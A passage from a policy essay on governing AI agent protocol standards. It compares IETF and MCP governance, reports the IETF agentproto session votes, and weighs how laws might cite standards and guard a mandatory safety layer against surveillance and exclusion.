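Optional fields can enlarge a layer until its users have little of it in common. Suppose an incident format has ten optional fields, and each of five developers fills in five of them at random. On average, only 10 × (1/2)^5, or about 0.3, of the fields will be filled in by all five. An insurer that needs one of these facts from every developer will usually have to ask some of them separately, which brings back the adapters the format was meant to remove.

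Hospitals have this problem with version 2 of HL7, a widely used format for exchanging patient data. Many of its fields are optional and hospitals can add their own, so engineers often have to work out the details of each new connection by hand. Options can also become compulsory without a vote. If the largest bank refuses agents that leave six optional fields blank, every developer whose agents make payments has to fill them in.

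One way to resist this is to put new functions in a new layer. APNIC's *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026) reports broad agreement at the IETF's July 2026 meeting that the Domain Name System should stick to naming and finding services and not store detailed information on what AI agents can do. A proposed group called DAWN would handle agent discovery instead.

Another approach is to add nothing. Model Context Protocol's *Agents Charter* gave a working group three options for agents that carry out long tasks over MCP: change an existing feature, add an optional extension, or document how to use what MCP already has. The last option requires no new fields, but it works only if developers follow the advice. Responsibility for such choices can shift quickly. *I Mapped Every MCP Working Group, Interest Group, And Extension* (Lane, 2026) reports that the group was changed from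 a working group to an interest group on 16 October 2026.

### Random selection and lifetime appointments

The IETF has no members. Anyone can join a working group, and people formally take part as individuals, whoever employs them. The chairs of a group decide when it has reached "rough consensus", often by asking people to hum. A nominating committee of ten contributors, chosen at random for one year, fills the leadership posts. People are eligible for the committee if, for example, they have attended three of the last five meetings. Twenty eligible people can petition for a recall committee, which can remove a leader by a three-quarters majority.

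A company therefore cannot buy a seat, but it can pay engineers to take part full-time. Bucknall and colleagues cite research showing that the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft standards from 2010 to 2019. Critics also say a confrontational culture keeps out non-profit organisations. Governments have no formal role, and people harmed by AI agents are unlikely to attend three meetings a year to discuss data fields.

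MCP has a very different governance structure. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation has eight platinum members, the most its charter allows: Amazon's cloud business AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The gold members share one board seat, and the silver and associate members have none. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter during a three-year startup period.

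Two lead maintainers have ultimate authority over MCP itself. They are appointed for life, and only they can propose changes to its governance rules. PyTorch, another Linux Foundation project, also has a lead maintainer without a fixed term, but a supermajority of its core maintainers can remove that person. Active contributors to Kubernetes, a third Linux Foundation project, elect its steering committee for two-year terms. So an industry foundation can hold its leaders accountable without copying the IETF.

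#### The case for a small group

A small group can keep a fast-growing design coherent and put security first without waiting for everyone to agree. MCP's revisions, dated March 2025, November 2025 and July 2026, suggest that such a group can also work quickly. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated control may help security, and they do not allege that anyone has abused it. They object that the lead maintainers could favour their employers' products or neglect a protection their employers did not want, and that nobody could remove those maintainers.

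Unhappy contributors may copy MCP's code and start a rival, but many of the companies whose support they would need already back MCP through the foundation. A2A, the most obvious alternative home for some of this work, joined the same foundation in August 2026. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced the move and includes a section headed "Neutral Governance". Bucknall and colleagues advise judging claims of neutrality by how a project operates.

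Concentrated control of a standard is easier to defend when companies can stop using it. A developer that dislikes MCP can connect its agents to tools in another way, with some extra work, but it could not lawfully opt out of a mandatory safety layer. The body running the layer would need a way to remove its leaders. It would also need seats for the people who read the records, such as insurers and accident investigators, since developers have reasons to keep the records short. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees Kubernetes, already has a board reserved for organisations that use its software but do not sell it.

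### The IETF's dispute over agentproto

The IETF's openness makes it slow. In July 2025 it sent an early proposal for an agent protocol to a session that could not form a working group (Peng, 2025, *Outcomes from the joint art and sec dispatch session @ IETF 123*). A proposed charter that Raggett (2026) circulated in January included a protocol for agents to collaborate, probably based on A2A. By July 2026 the proposal, known as agentproto, consisted mainly of a protocol for long-running sessions between agents, or between agents and tools, and a framework showing how this protocol would fit with existing standards.

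The IETF said that several agent protocols overlapped and competed, and that it wanted to identify which building blocks "genuinely need to be standardized". On 23 July, 368 people attended a session in Vienna on whether to form a working group, according to the IETF attendance list. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft its chairs had yet to review, gives the results of the show of hands.

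| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should a group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Some people who rejected the scope must also have voted to form the group. They may have expected to rewrite the charter first, since the chairs were inviting changes. Laurent Ciavaglia, a proponent, also warned against confusing "is it correct" with "is it complete".

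Several speakers wanted a smaller scope. Brian Trammell asked for the "minimum viable set of primitives", which is close to Beck's test of minimal sufficiency. Stephen Farrell suggested dropping the framework and waiting until someone had shown that agents could safely pass complicated permissions to one another. Artur Hecker thought the protocol should carry only basic information and pointers to data it would not interpret, because otherwise the group would never finish. Ted Hardie, by contrast, wanted the framework first and the group to concentrate on how information about a task follows it from one organisation to another.

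Other speakers feared that the group would leave out what a safety law needs most. Altanai Bisht objected that the charter ruled out all work on the security of agents' behaviour, although a protocol could carry signals that help applications detect misuse. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that sessions end and credentials expire, so an audit is useful only if investigators can still identify who was responsible for the agent. Pamela Dingle noted that sessions are easy to start but hard to revoke. Lawmakers therefore cannot assume that an industry communication protocol will identify an accountable party.

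Few people volunteered to implement the protocols, which is another warning, although the chairs added that question during the session and fewer people answered it. The IETF expects working software, which MCP and A2A already have. One participant asked why those communities would rebuild their systems on a new IETF protocol. Another noted that the next version of MCP would remove its sessions, just as the IETF was considering whether to standardise them. A participant from MCP had proposed a change to the charter, which suggests some cooperation.

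The show of hands was not binding, and the July session ended without a chartered group. The organisers planned a new mailing list and a revised scope. In November, 16 months after the early proposal, the IETF agenda for a separate session on auditing agents listed agentproto as related work. A legislature that waited for the IETF to settle the design could wait a long time, but it could learn from the discussions where engineers disagree.

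### Three ways to cite a standard in law

A statute can name a fixed edition of a standard, name "the current version", or tell an agency to set the fields.

| What the statute names | Speed | Legitimacy | Free access to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed edition | Quick to start, but each revision needs a new law | Legislators can read the text before they vote | They can insist on it for that edition |
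| The current version | Changes as soon as the standards body publishes | A private body can change legal duties | The body could charge for later editions |
| An agency that sets the fields | Often months or years for each revision | The public can comment and courts can review the result | The agency can publish its own fields free, but may cite a private standard |

A law that cites a fixed edition of a standard can keep that edition in force long after it is outdated. US workplace rules on forklift trucks, adopted in the early 1970s, cited a design standard from 1969, and in 2022 the responsible agency was still only proposing to update the reference. Digital standards can become outdated much faster. If a law passed in January 2025 had cited the only edition of MCP then available, it would have fixed a version that did not require authentication for remote servers.

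Naming "the current version" would avoid this, but it would let MCP's two lead maintainers change what the law required of every developer. Such a law could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States, where courts limit how far the government can transfer its power to private bodies. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy, largely because the FCC kept final authority. That reasoning suggests a law would be safer from such a challenge if an agency had to approve each new edition.

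Agencies can be slow too, as the long delay in CISA's rule on reporting cyber incidents shows. But an agency can correct a field without asking the legislature to reopen the whole law, and it has to hear objections from people with no seat at a standards body.

#### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act combines these approaches. The law states broad requirements for high-risk systems, and the European Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the details in harmonised standards. Once the Commission has published a reference to a particular edition of a standard, authorities presume that a company following that edition meets the requirements it covers.

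The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures, including the option of publishing some drafts without a final vote, hoping to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. That was still too late for the rules' original start in August, and the Commission cited the missing standards as a main reason for proposing the postponement that became law in July.

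Delegating the details therefore also delayed the duties. The European committees had to agree on difficult subjects such as risk management and human oversight, so agreeing on four fields for an agent identifier in a thin layer should take less time. Even so, a law whose starting date depends on a private body should include a fallback. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if suitable standards do not arrive.

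The haste also hurt the process's legitimacy, because skipping the final vote denies national standards bodies a last chance to object. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, had already complained in early 2025 that more than half the members of the main AI committee came from companies or consultancies.

Whether standards must be free to read is still unsettled. CEN and CENELEC's members usually sell theirs, so a small developer may have to pay to learn how to comply. In a case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest required their disclosure. A US appeals court held in 2023 that a non-profit could post standards that had become law. Neither ruling requires standards bodies to put every text online themselves. The IETF and MCP specifications are already free, which is a practical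 reason to prefer standards of that kind.

An AI safety layer would probably work best if a statute listed the necessary uses and the facts that must be available, and an agency approved dated editions of the format. Developers could use either the old or the new edition for a set period. The agency would publish the text for free and supply an interim format if the standards body was late.

### A place to watch and a place to exclude

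A layer that every agent must use is a convenient place for surveillance. Suppose banks check an agent's label with a central registry before each payment. The registry's log would show which agents dealt with which banks, and when, even if the labels contained no names. A government could use the log to track the agents of a newspaper or an opposition party. Permanent labels also make it possible to track individual users.

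Criminals and foreign governments may exploit the same access. A 1994 US law requires telephone companies to build their networks so that the police can tap calls. In 2024 investigators found that Chinese hackers had broken into several of these companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The IETF had decided in 2000 not to consider wiretapping requirements in its standards, partly because wiretapping requirements would make protocols more complex and less secure. Under that policy, a government that wanted hidden access to a safety layer would need someone other than the IETF to design it.

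If agents need a credential to do business, whoever controls the credentials could shut some of them out. In 2022 Ukraine's government asked ICANN, which coordinates internet names, to cut off Russia's national domains. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the system running, not to punish anyone. An agent registry would receive similar requests, and one that answered to a single government would find it harder to refuse.

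Engineers and lawyers have several safeguards to choose from:

- **Bulk lists.** Banks can download the whole list of withdrawn credentials and check it themselves, so the registry does not learn which agents they deal with.
- **Limited disclosure.** Speakers at the agentproto session suggested passing on evidence of a task's purpose without the identity of the person who requested it, and giving each agent only the information it needs.
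- **Separate records.** Issuers can keep owners' names apart from transaction records, and the law can require a court order to combine them.
- **Appeals.** A developer that loses its credentials can receive written reasons and a quick hearing. An emergency suspension can lapse after a few days unless an independent body confirms it.
- **Several issuers.** A developer that one issuer has unfairly rejected can go to another.

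The last safeguard conflicts with the purpose of the layer, because a dishonest developer can also switch to the issuer with the weakest checks. Someone must then supervise the issuers, and that supervisor can exclude thousands of agents at once by removing the issuer that vouches for them. Browser makers have long had similar power over certificate authorities. When Google and Mozilla lost confidence in Symantec's certificates in 2017, they phased them out over many months, which gave website owners time to find another supplier. An AI regulator could give an issuer's honest customers similar notice while immediately suspending any agent that was doing harm.
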